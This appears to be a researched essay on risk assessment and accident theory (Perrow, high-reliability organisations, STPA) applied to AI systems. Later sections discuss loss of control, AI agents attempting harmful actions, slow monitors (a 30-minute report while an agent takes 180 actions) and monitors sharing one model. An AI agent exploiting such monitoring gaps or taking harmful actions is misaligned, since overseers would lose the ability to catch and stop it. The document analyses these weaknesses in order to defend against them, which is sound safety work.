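An engineer can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and lines, and from how they connect. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025), this is harder for AI because a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour may change whenever its developers retrain it. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

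One proposed method is for assessors to work through an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm, and record the assumptions behind every estimate. They give each likelihood as a range, typically spanning a factor of ten, instead of a single number. To estimate the likelihood of a harmful scenario, they multiply the probability that the system has an ability, the probability that someone would misuse it if it exists, and the probability that this misuse would cause harm.

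Giving each factor as a range avoids false precision, but the uncertainty grows quickly. If each of the three factors has a tenfold range, their product has a thousandfold range, such as from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. An estimate that wide might be enough to distinguish a negligible risk from an intolerable one, but not to show that a new safeguard had halved the risk.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has attempted more detailed estimates for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. In each, the expected annual damage depends on the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The paper divides an attack into steps from a standard catalogue, all of which the attacker has to complete.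 As with the 1,000 essential parts, the chances multiply, but here the long chain works against the attacker. Even modest help with each step could therefore matter. In an attack with ten steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 70% to 80% would raise the chance of completing the attack from about 3% to 11%.

Murray and colleagues started with estimates for attackers who use little or no AI, then asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one kind of attack, ransomware on small and medium-sized firms. For the wider set of risk models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and a human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. A computer then drew thousands of random combinations from the estimated ranges to estimate the spread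 of possible losses.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected losses. In the other two, the estimated losses fell, partly because the simulated experts thought AI would hinder the attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which lowered the averages. For the ransomware attack, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The ranking of the nine attacks is also weakly supported because it relies on the simulated experts, which undermines the usual defence that such models rank risks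 correctly even when their totals are wrong.

Cyberattacks are a relatively easy case because criminals have carried out many of them. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that the same approach breaks down for loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. They say that there is no established way to divide the path to such an event into measurable steps, and that no such catastrophe has ever happened. They also say that tests of a model's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do) are too immature to supply reliable numbers. SaferAI's researchers are more hopeful. Murray and colleagues say in their paper on the method that they designed it to cover loss of control, although they have tested it extensively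 only on cyberattacks. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI is a co-author of both the cyberattack models and Carlucci's paper.

The absence of past catastrophes is the weakest of Carlucci and colleagues' reasons. Rasmussen's team also had almost no core melts to count, so it estimated the risk from records of how often pumps, valves and other parts failed. AI developers have no equivalent records, so the missing steps and measurements matter more for them.

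An analyst might estimate the risk from how many tasks AI agents perform, how often an agent tries to do something seriously harmful, how often the safeguards miss it, and how much damage follows. How often an agent tries is hard to measure. Suppose a company's agents perform a million tasks a day. If 10,000 representative tests produce no harmful attempts, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300 attempts a day. Ruling out a rate above one attempt a day with the same confidence would take about three million representative tests without a harmful attempt, and the developer might have to repeat them for each new model.

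Carlucci and colleagues also set aside fault trees, arguing that the method traces accidents to broken parts and needs an identifiable event to start the sequence. The first objection is slightly overstated. Teikari counts human errors and missing signals among the events a tree can contain, and JPL's experts included a false signal from a working sensor. The second objection is harder to answer, because people could lose control of an AI system gradually, through many small decisions to check its work less often.

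AI companies typically add safeguards when a model passes a threshold on tests of dangerous abilities, without estimating the risk numerically. Murray and colleagues point out that the companies therefore can't say how much the safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are enough. For loss of control, nobody can yet calculate a total probability that deserves much trust. Analysts can still draw the tree without probabilities and look for any single assumption that would defeat several safeguards if it were false. For example, two monitors that run on the same model both depend on that model being reliable.

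## Whether organisations can run complex systems safely

The fault that probably destroyed Mars Polar Lander went undetected partly because an engineer missed a review and nobody repeated a test. A better-run project might have caught it. Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about how far good management can prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work every day and seldom had accidents.

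### Perrow's argument

Perrow published his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) and summarised it in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. His premise is that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all fail, so engineers add safeguards such as alarms and backups.

His next premise concerns interactive complexity, in which parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so trouble in one can cause trouble in the other. An assembly line is more linear, because a breakdown in the middle doesn't interact in surprising ways with one near the end. In a complex system, two or more small failures can combine to defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators. Engineers cannot prepare for every combination, because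 possible pairs of faults, like possible interfaces between parts, soon become too numerous to check.

Perrow's remaining premise is about tight coupling, where one event quickly forces the next and leaves little time or slack to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can teach if a lecturer falls ill and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so engineers can understand what is happening even if they cannot stop it collapsing.

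Perrow concludes that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, failures will eventually combine in a way the operators don't understand. He calls the result a system accident, or a normal accident. "Normal" means that the accident follows from the nature of the system, even if it is very rare. He sorts technologies on a grid by complexity and coupling.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
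|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

Perrow also doubted that managers could make a system safe through better organisation if it was both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top see the whole system. But only the operators on the spot can make sense of an unusual combination of small failures, so a complex system also needs local control. He found no good way to have both, and recommended that society abandon, shrink or redesign any such system whose accidents could kill hundreds of people at once.

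The inevitability of accidents is a weaker reason to abandon a technology than it seems. If a system has a constant chance *p* of an accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches certainty as the years pass, however small *p* is. Over a century, an annual risk of 1 in 100 gives a 63% chance of an accident, and one of 1 in 10,000 gives a 1% chance. A society could reasonably refuse the first technology and accept the second. The case for abandoning a technology therefore depends on the size of *p*, which Perrow's premises do not establish.

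### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, and published an early version as *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the sequence. At about 4 a.m., the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off.

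Cooling water escaped as steam for more than two hours. No instrument measured the water level around the reactor core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. That level was high, so they cut back the emergency cooling water to avoid filling the pressurizer completely. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate as the pressure fell. The core overheated, and more than half of it melted.

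The radioactive release was small. The NRC puts the average dose to the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. But according to Perrow, the whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident hadn't worked out what was happening.

Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, three of which had happened before, and says the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. This supports his premise about complexity, but is weaker support for the claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling before they noticed the valve was open. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send plants new instructions, but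 the warning did not reach Three Mile Island. An organisation that passed on bad news promptly would have had a good chance of preventing the accident.

The premise about tight coupling also fits the accident only loosely. The operators had well over an hour to close a backup valve before the core was in serious trouble, but they did not know what was wrong. The regulator's later reforms addressed this problem with better instruments, new training for operators, and at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

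### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

The Berkeley group, which began its work in 1984, included the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin. They studied an electricity grid in California, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and called the organisations that ran them "high-reliability organisations".

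An aircraft carrier seems hard to run safely. Planes take off and land on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that nearly the whole crew changed about every forty months, and half the officers left each year. Nobody knew every task involved in launching and landing the planes safely.

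The researchers expected rigid obedience and often saw it, but not during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt flying if they saw danger. Superiors did not punish sailors who stopped operations by mistake, and often praised those who were right. This partly answers Perrow's dilemma, because a ship with a formal central command could decentralise decisions when events moved fast.

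Constant turnover also meant that everyone except the most junior crew members taught as well as learned, and long-serving petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship. New officers questioned old routines and the petty officers defended them, so people kept re-examining procedures that a settled crew might have taken for granted. The Navy was also slow to replace methods that worked, so operators with sophisticated radar still logged data in grease pencil.

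The closest thing to an experiment came when the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and Rochlin and colleagues judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This evidence comes from one ship and an observer's judgement, but it is better than a list of admirable habits because it shows what happened when a supposed cause of safety was reduced.

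The psychologist Karl Weick and his co-authors later summarised the research as five habits. People in these organisations look hard for small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to whoever has the most relevant experience.

It is hard to say how much these habits improve safety. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. But these figures cover the whole Navy, which had fewer aircraft by 2015, and carriers had by then gained angled decks and better landing aids. Dulac, Marais and Leveson say in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that carrier landings still have a higher accident rate than many other hazardous activities.

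Critics also attack the definition of a highly reliable organisation. Roberts proposed that an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. An organisation that could fail at any second would meet that standard after one day without a disaster. The sociologist Mathilde Bourrier (2011) adds that the researchers decided in advance which organisations qualified. Studying organisations chosen for their good records cannot show that their habits caused those records, because other organisations may have had the same habits and worse luck.

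Air traffic control is a poor counterexample to Perrow for a different reason. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Perrow says much the same about the rules on separation. If both are right, air traffic control is safe because engineers moved it out of the category of complex, tightly coupled systems that Perrow considers dangerous, which supports his theory.

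The carriers' rule about stopping also depends on the design around it. Leveson and colleagues observe that a sailor can only abort a landing, which in open sky nearly always leaves the aircraft safe. At a busy airport, pilots who aborted a landing have come close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilots' decisions were reasonable, but they could not see the other traffic. Whoever designs the runways and procedures has to fix this.

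### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a favourable test for the Berkeley group, because the forces were disciplined, well funded and intensely concerned with avoiding accidents. Sagan still found a long series of near misses.

Wikipedia's *Nuclear close calls* describes a false alarm in November 1961. A single relay station in Colorado failed, and the headquarters of the US bomber force lost contact with the air defence command and several early-warning radar sites. The communication lines were supposed to be independent, so staff thought only a remarkable coincidence or an attack could have cut them all. They prepared the entire ready force for take-off. Aircraft already in the air then confirmed that no attack seemed to be under way.

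During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States ended its practice of keeping armed bombers in the air the next day. The bomber had been watching the radar station at Thule so that commanders could tell a broken communication line from an attack. Sagan pointed out that if it had crashed onto the station, commanders would have lost the radar and the aircraft together, as they would in a real attack. Keeping aircraft in the air had helped settle the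 alarm of 1961, but in this case it could have caused a more serious false alarm.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better. He added that military units often failed to learn from accidents, or drew the wrong lessons, because they had their own interests to protect. However, no accident has set off a nuclear explosion. Leveson and colleagues observe that the same near misses could be evidence of either good luck or effective defences. The 1961 incident supports the defences, because the commanders used a check that existed for the purpose, but the 1962 outcome depended on a man in a car, which suggests luck.

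### Can Perrow's theory be wrong?

Each of Perrow's arguments is reasonable, but together they leave few events that could count against him. He expects system accidents to be rare, so a long record without accidents does not refute him. He puts preventable accidents in another category, so they do not refute him either. He says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because in each case people made large and avoidable mistakes. He also explains why catastrophes are rarer than dangerous plants. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal's, but the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses prevented a disaster.

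Perrow saw another problem himself. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reproduce, he admits that he may have inferred an industry's complexity and coupling partly from how often it had accidents. If so, the grid was bound to match the accident record, because it was partly based on that record.

Leveson and colleagues try to test Perrow's grid, which classifies systems by complexity and coupling. Nuclear weapons and airliners fall in the cell for complex, tightly coupled systems, which Perrow considers the most dangerous, yet they have good safety records. Oil refineries and mines have had many accidents. Perrow can answer that his theory predicts which kind of accident a system will have, but does little to predict the total number. He attributes most mining accidents to the failure of a single component. A stronger objection is that Perrow rates whole industries, although complexity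 and coupling depend on the particular design. Two reactors can use the same nuclear reaction but differ greatly in how much time operators have to respond.

A fair test would therefore compare designs with similar hazards within one industry. Perrow reports that Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker did this for petroleum and chemical plants in 1999 and that their results supported the theory.

The year 2000 was another test, because many computers stored years as two digits and might have failed on 1 January. According to the publisher's description of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow's 1999 postscript presented the problem as the "quintessential" normal accident of the time. Some computers failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow credited much of this to repairs made beforehand, but he also conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

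So part of the theory can be tested. Evidence could show that complex, tightly coupled designs are no more prone to system accidents than others, though the little evidence available suggests that they are more prone. But no safety record, however long, could refute the claim that such accidents are inevitable.

Leveson and colleagues think both sides start by wrongly treating reliability and safety as the same thing. The Berkeley group did so in the name it chose. The operators at Three Mile Island were reliable in the engineer's sense because they followed their training, but they made the accident worse. A sailor who prevents a crash by breaking a bad rule is unreliable in that sense but acts safely. The criticism is less damaging to Perrow because, although he defines accidents as failures, he counts faulty designs among the things that fail. He could therefore accept the loss of Mars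 Polar Lander as a system accident.

The confusion matters because it encourages people to seek safety in backups, a danger Perrow understood. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where engineers had fitted a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues say that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only redundancy as a remedy, when engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. This criticism is unfair to his later article, which recommends loosening the coupling of dangerous systems and moving pools of spent fuel away from reactors. The two sides agree on many of the remedies, but Perrow doubts that the people who profit from such systems will accept the loss of efficiency.

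### How safe practice wears away

Both theories describe organisations in detail but explain little about how they change. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer (not the Norman Rasmussen who led the Reactor Safety Study), proposed a model of this change in 1997. He pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do the job to avoid overwork. Both pressures tend to push the work towards the accident boundary. People also get constant feedback about money and tiredness, but may get none about safety until they have crossed that boundary.

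In this model, work can also move away from danger, as Hulme, Stanton and colleagues note in *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, which reviews methods for analysing accidents. The direction depends on outside pressures and on how well information travels between levels of the organisation. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson extend the idea by using feedback loops to simulate common flaws in safety culture.

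How strictly operators follow rules is a poor measure of how close the boundary is. Dulac and colleagues say that operators almost never follow written procedures exactly. Even in nuclear plants, researchers who watched operators depart from the rules found that doing so was usually sensible, given the workload and time available.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines, from a sociologist's perspective, how NASA came to launch the Space Shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the Shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but in 1981 engineers found that it had eroded one of them. They calculated that the ring still had a margin of safety and accepted the risk. As more flights came back with eroded rings, they counted each safe return as evidence that the next launch would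 be safe. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of a known fault the normalisation of deviance.

She found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules, doing the required analysis and reviews at each step, so telling everyone to obey the rules would not have prevented the accident. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers reversed the advice. A joint failed the next morning, and seven astronauts died. Dulac and colleagues add that confidence in the backup O-ring had contributed to the decision, but the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second.

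The pattern looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Dulac and colleagues report that at any time the Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers, each allowing flight despite a problem that engineers had not fully resolved. Most of these problems never caused an accident. To apply Vaughan's idea before an accident, an organisation would need to write down what result would make it stop, and then notice if it changed that limit.

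NASA lost Columbia in February 2003. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing, and the damaged wing failed on re-entry, killing seven more astronauts. The investigation board found that NASA had largely repeated the mistakes it made with the O-rings. The original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but it shed foam on most flights, and managers came to see this as a maintenance problem. When engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, managers did not pursue the request. The board judged that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had.

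Schedule pressure was part of that culture. Before the accident, NASA had given Shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to the launch of the next major section of the International Space Station. Vaughan helped with the board's analysis, so its conclusion is not fully independent confirmation of her theory. But the physical facts are similar enough that the comparison doesn't depend on her.

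### Modelling ordinary variation

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, designed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to identify how ordinary variation in several activities can combine to cause an accident. Hulme and colleagues explain that the analyst lists the activities, called functions in FRAM, and describes each by six aspects.

On 6 March 1987, for example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. An analyst would list closing the doors as one function.

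| Aspect | Closing the bow doors |
|---|---|
| Input | The call to prepare for departure |
| Output | Closed doors |
| Precondition | All vehicles are on board |
| Resource | A crew member at the controls |
| Time | The gap between loading and departure |
| Control | An officer's check |

The analyst then asks how each function varies in practice. On the day of the accident, the crew member who should have closed the doors slept through the call. The officer supervising the loading left for another post, believing that someone was coming to close the doors. The ship was late, and the captain assumed everything was ready because no one had reported a problem.

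Next, the analyst links the functions. Closed doors are an output of one function and should be a precondition of another, leaving port. The diagram would show that the captain, who could not see the doors from the bridge, received no information about whether they were closed. Finally, the analyst looks for ways to reduce or monitor the variation. In this case, an indicator light on the bridge would have shown the captain whether the doors were closed.

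The boundary could be wider. Jens Rasmussen's analysis of the disaster, which Leveson and colleagues reproduce, includes the separate decisions of people who designed the ship and the harbour, managed the cargo and set the timetable. For instance, the port's ramp did not fit the ship, so the crew lowered the bow for loading, which brought the open doors closer to the water.

FRAM does not calculate how likely an accident is or how much variation is too much. An analyst who knows the outcome can easily pick out the combination of variations that mattered, but the same diagram drawn before the accident would contain many harmless combinations. There is also little evidence from practice. Hulme and colleagues found 73 published accident analyses that used one of four systems methods, and only four used FRAM. That count understates FRAM's use because the review excluded studies of normal work.

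### AI on Perrow's grid

Researchers began applying Perrow's theory to AI before today's agents existed. Matthijs Maas wrote about "normal AI accidents" in 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy cite Maas when they warn that competition to deploy quickly can lead developers to neglect testing. They classed the AI of the time as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems passed one model's output to another, and predicted that future systems would be complex and tightly coupled, like nuclear plants.

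Their evidence for complexity includes the 175 billion adjustable values in GPT-3, an early language model. That many values make the model hard to understand, but Perrow's concept is about unexpected interactions, and a model that only prints text for one reader has few ways to interact with anything. Their other example, translation software, is better. Older programs worked in separate steps, and developers could check the result of each. A neural network does the whole job at once, so developers have no intermediate results to check for errors.

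Coupling depends mostly on what people connect to the model. Bianchi and colleagues mention a translation system that turned "good morning" in a post into "attack them", which led to a man's arrest. If the police had asked an Arabic speaker to read the post first, the mistake would have been harmless. In another of their examples, children used a voice assistant to order toys on a parent's credit card. This was annoying but loosely coupled, since parents can usually return toys.

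Developers now routinely give models tools and connect them to each other, so the remark that few systems work this way is out of date. This doesn't mean that all AI has moved to the dangerous cell. The table places four kinds of deployment on the grid.

| Deployment | Interactions | Coupling | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot drafts a letter that a person reads before sending | Few | Loose | Little is needed |
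| Coding agent proposes changes that wait for review | Complex | Loose while reviewers keep up | Smaller changes, released in stages |
| Agent changes a company's live servers | Complex | Tight | Narrow permissions, backups, a delay before irreversible steps |
| Language model gives driving commands to a car | Complex | Tight | No access to brakes or steering |

In the third case, Carlucci and colleagues (2026), writing about coding agents inside an AI company, question whether a monitor that reports after 30 minutes is fast enough. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time. The company can discard them all if the agent was editing a separate copy of the code, but if it was deleting records or sending payments, the company can only use the report to help explain the damage.

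Bianchi and colleagues suggest using a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation to loosen the coupling between a language model and a car. This could work for choosing a destination, but not for emergency braking. Even when there is time to confirm, people can check less carefully over time, as Rasmussen's model would predict. Suppose a reviewer gets 200 requests a day and spends two minutes on each, which takes nearly seven hours. After months without a serious problem, the reviewer might spend 20 seconds on each and finish in just over an hour. The company's official procedure would be the same, but the system would have become more tightly coupled. Using FRAM, Carlucci and colleagues raise a similar concern that routine variation could gradually weaken an AI developer's safeguards.

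On aircraft carriers, anyone can stop the work, and that rule seems worth adopting wherever stopping is safe. A company can usually pause a coding agent without harm. An agent that is steering a car or is halfway through moving a database needs a safe way to stop that engineers have designed and tested beforehand.

Separate deployments can also be linked unintentionally. Thousands of companies may run agents on the same model, so one bad update could cause the same mistake in all of them at once. The Y2K bug caused only isolated failures in January 2000, which suggests that widespread faults need not combine into a disaster, but people knew the date of that problem years in advance.

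The other lessons from high-reliability organisations are harder to apply to AI. The people on the carriers changed constantly, but the aircraft and the tasks changed slowly enough for experience to accumulate. A frontier AI developer may keep its staff for years but replace the model every few months, and what the staff learned from the old model may not hold for the new one.

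## Safety as a control problem

Perrow and the Berkeley group explained accidents mainly through failures, and through the backups and habits that might contain them. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, starts instead from constraints, which are limits on a system's behaviour. For example, Mars Polar Lander must not hit the ground harder than it can withstand, and water must not touch the methyl isocyanate stored at the Bhopal pesticide plant. In Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident occurs when nothing enforces such a constraint, whether or not any part breaks. Broken parts still matter because they are one way to lose control.

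Leveson distinguishes passive controls, which enforce a constraint just by being present, from active controls, which have to detect a condition, interpret it, and respond. Old railway signals used a passive control, a weighted arm that dropped to "stop" if the cable snapped. Similarly, a high-voltage socket can sit behind a door that carries part of its circuit, so that opening the door cuts the power. An active control would use a sensor on the door and a computer that switches off the socket, but the sensor, computer, and switch would all have to work before anyone touched the socket. Active controls are more flexible and work over long distances, but they can go wrong in more ways.

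### The control loop

An active control works as a loop. Leveson and Thomas use the example of the automatic brakes that slow an airliner after landing. The controller is a computer with a goal, a set of rules for choosing commands, and a process model, which is a stored record of the state of whatever it controls (here, whether the aircraft is flying, rolling or stopped). The computer sends a command to an actuator (a hydraulic valve), which acts on the process (the turning wheels). Sensors measure the speed of the wheels and the weight on them, and this feedback updates the process model. Human controllers have a process model too, usually called a mental model.

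Each part of the loop can go wrong.

| Part | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Controller | Loses power, or takes too long to process the landing |
| Process model | Records "stopped" while the aircraft is still rolling |
| Command | Never reaches the valve because of a wiring error |
| Actuator | Valve opens too slowly |
| Process | Tyres slide on a wet runway, so braking has little effect |
| Sensor | Reports zero speed because a wheel has locked |
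| Feedback | Arrives late because a filter smooths the signal |

A control loop can fail even when every part works. For example, anti-skid brakes can stop a wheel for a moment while the aircraft is still moving. The sensor correctly reports that the wheel's speed is zero, the computer's process model changes to show the aircraft as stopped, and the computer stops braking. Leveson thinks a mismatch between the process model and reality can explain most accidents in which working parts interact badly.

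People's models can be wrong in the same way. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed softly in Moscow in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore treated the aircraft as still in the air and blocked the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

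Separate control loops can also conflict. Two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002 after an automatic collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller gave contradictory instructions. One crew followed the system and the other followed the controller. Leveson says the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same instructions.

### Analysing a train door

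System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this loop to look for possible accidents before they happen. It starts with the losses to prevent and works down from there, so engineers can begin before they have a detailed design. Thomas (2012) works through the example of an automatic train door in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*.

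**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The losses are injuries to people who fall out of the train, are in the way of a closing door, or cannot get out in an emergency. Thomas identifies three hazards that could lead to them:

- H1: the doors close on someone in the doorway.
- H2: the doors are open when the train is moving or is not lined up with a platform.
- H3: people cannot get out in an emergency.

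Reversing each hazard gives a constraint. For H1, the doors must not close on anyone.

The second step is to describe the control structure. The controller is a computer that can send the door's motor four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. Sensors report the door's position and whether someone is in the doorway. The computer also receives signals about whether the train is moving, whether it is lined up with a platform, and whether there is an emergency. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on the same example, lists the values that the process model can hold for each of these five things, including "unknown" for every one.

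In **step 3**, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A command can create a hazard in four ways, so the analyst checks each command for all four. The table covers the two main commands.

| Command | Not given | Wrongly given | Badly timed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | In an emergency (H3), or after the doors have closed on someone (H1) | While the train is moving or away from a platform (H2) | Before the train stops (H2), or late in an emergency (H3) | Stops too soon in an emergency (H3) |
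| Close | Before the train leaves (H2) | With someone in the doorway (H1), or during an evacuation (H3) | Before passengers finish boarding (H1), or after the train starts moving (H2) | Stops before the doors are fully closed (H2) |

The table does not include the case where doors stay shut at an ordinary station stop, because this would annoy passengers but cause none of the three hazards. It would belong in the table if the operator counted delay as a loss.

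Thomas also proposes a more systematic way to fill in the table. He describes each unsafe control action by the controller, the command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the context. In the slides, the context has five variables. Door position has four values and the others have three each, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 contexts. With four commands, each given or withheld, there are 2,592 combinations. A computer can list them all, and engineers can then cross out the harmless ones. Many combinations can also be merged. For example, opening the doors while the train is moving is hazardous wherever the train is.

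The method can also expose contradictory requirements for a controller. If giving a command and withholding it would both create a hazard in the same context, no rule for the controller can be safe. A fire on a moving train might be such a case, because people could fall through open doors or be trapped behind closed ones. The remedy has to come from outside the door controller, and Thomas suggests giving passengers a way into the next carriage.

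In step 4, the analyst identifies **loss scenarios** by asking why a controller might give an unsafe command and why a safe command might not take effect. For example, a broken sensor could cause the controller to close the doors when someone is in the doorway. If the sensor sends a signal only when something blocks the doorway, it sends nothing when it loses power. The process model then records the doorway as clear, and the doors close on a passenger.

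The design requires the controller to record the doorway as "unknown" when it has no recent valid reading, and not to close the doors in that state. A train with a failed sensor then cannot leave, so staff need a way to close the doors after checking the doorway themselves. The guard who does this becomes another controller whose commands the analyst has to check.

*Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025), an MIT thesis on plans to partly automate Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen, considers another scenario, in which a train departs with an undetected passenger between its doors and the platform doors. This could happen without anything breaking if one sensor covered the train's doorway, another covered the platform's, and the passenger stood in the gap between them. Both sensors would correctly report a clear doorway, both sets of doors would close, and the train would leave with the passenger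 trapped beside it.

H1 does not quite cover this case, because neither door closes on the passenger. Leveson and Thomas expect such discoveries and tell analysts to add the missing hazard. The new design requirement is that the train must not be able to leave until something has confirmed that the gap is empty. Leveson and Thomas also advise against naming a solution too early. Engineers could add a sensor, but a passive control, such as making the gap too narrow to stand in, might be better.

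The analysis produces requirements rather than probabilities. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume the worst case and to list an unsafe command even if a safeguard should stop it from doing harm. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations aviation agency, notes that some people see the lack of numbers as a hindrance. Analysts can still rank their findings by the severity of the loss, but this ranking leaves out likelihood, which a train operator that can afford to fix only half of the problems would also want to know.

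### Google's quota incident

A hazard can exist long before an accident happens. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) describe an example from Google, where they work. Google gives many of its internal services a quota of computing resources. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors how much each service uses and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. One obvious unsafe control action is cutting a quota below what the service needs.

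Google's engineers had paid close attention to how the rightsizer adjusted quotas. They understood less about the feedback it relied on, a usage figure that came from several data collectors and a complicated calculation. In 2021 the figure for a critical service was far too low, so the rightsizer, working as designed, calculated a new quota well below what the service was using.

Google had built in a delay of several weeks before the cut so that someone could intervene if it was wrong. But nobody received notice that it was pending, and when it took effect it caused a significant outage.

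The service ran normally during those weeks, so engineers looking for failures would have found none. The system was loosely coupled by Perrow's standard, since there was plenty of time to act, but the delay was useless because nobody knew about it. A safer design would compare the usage figure with an independent measurement and notify the service's owners before any large cut.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that STPA has since uncovered hundreds of scenarios in Google's systems, and that each analysis takes only weeks of engineer time. The quota incident illustrates the method well but is weak evidence for it, because they already knew about the outage when they described the analysis.

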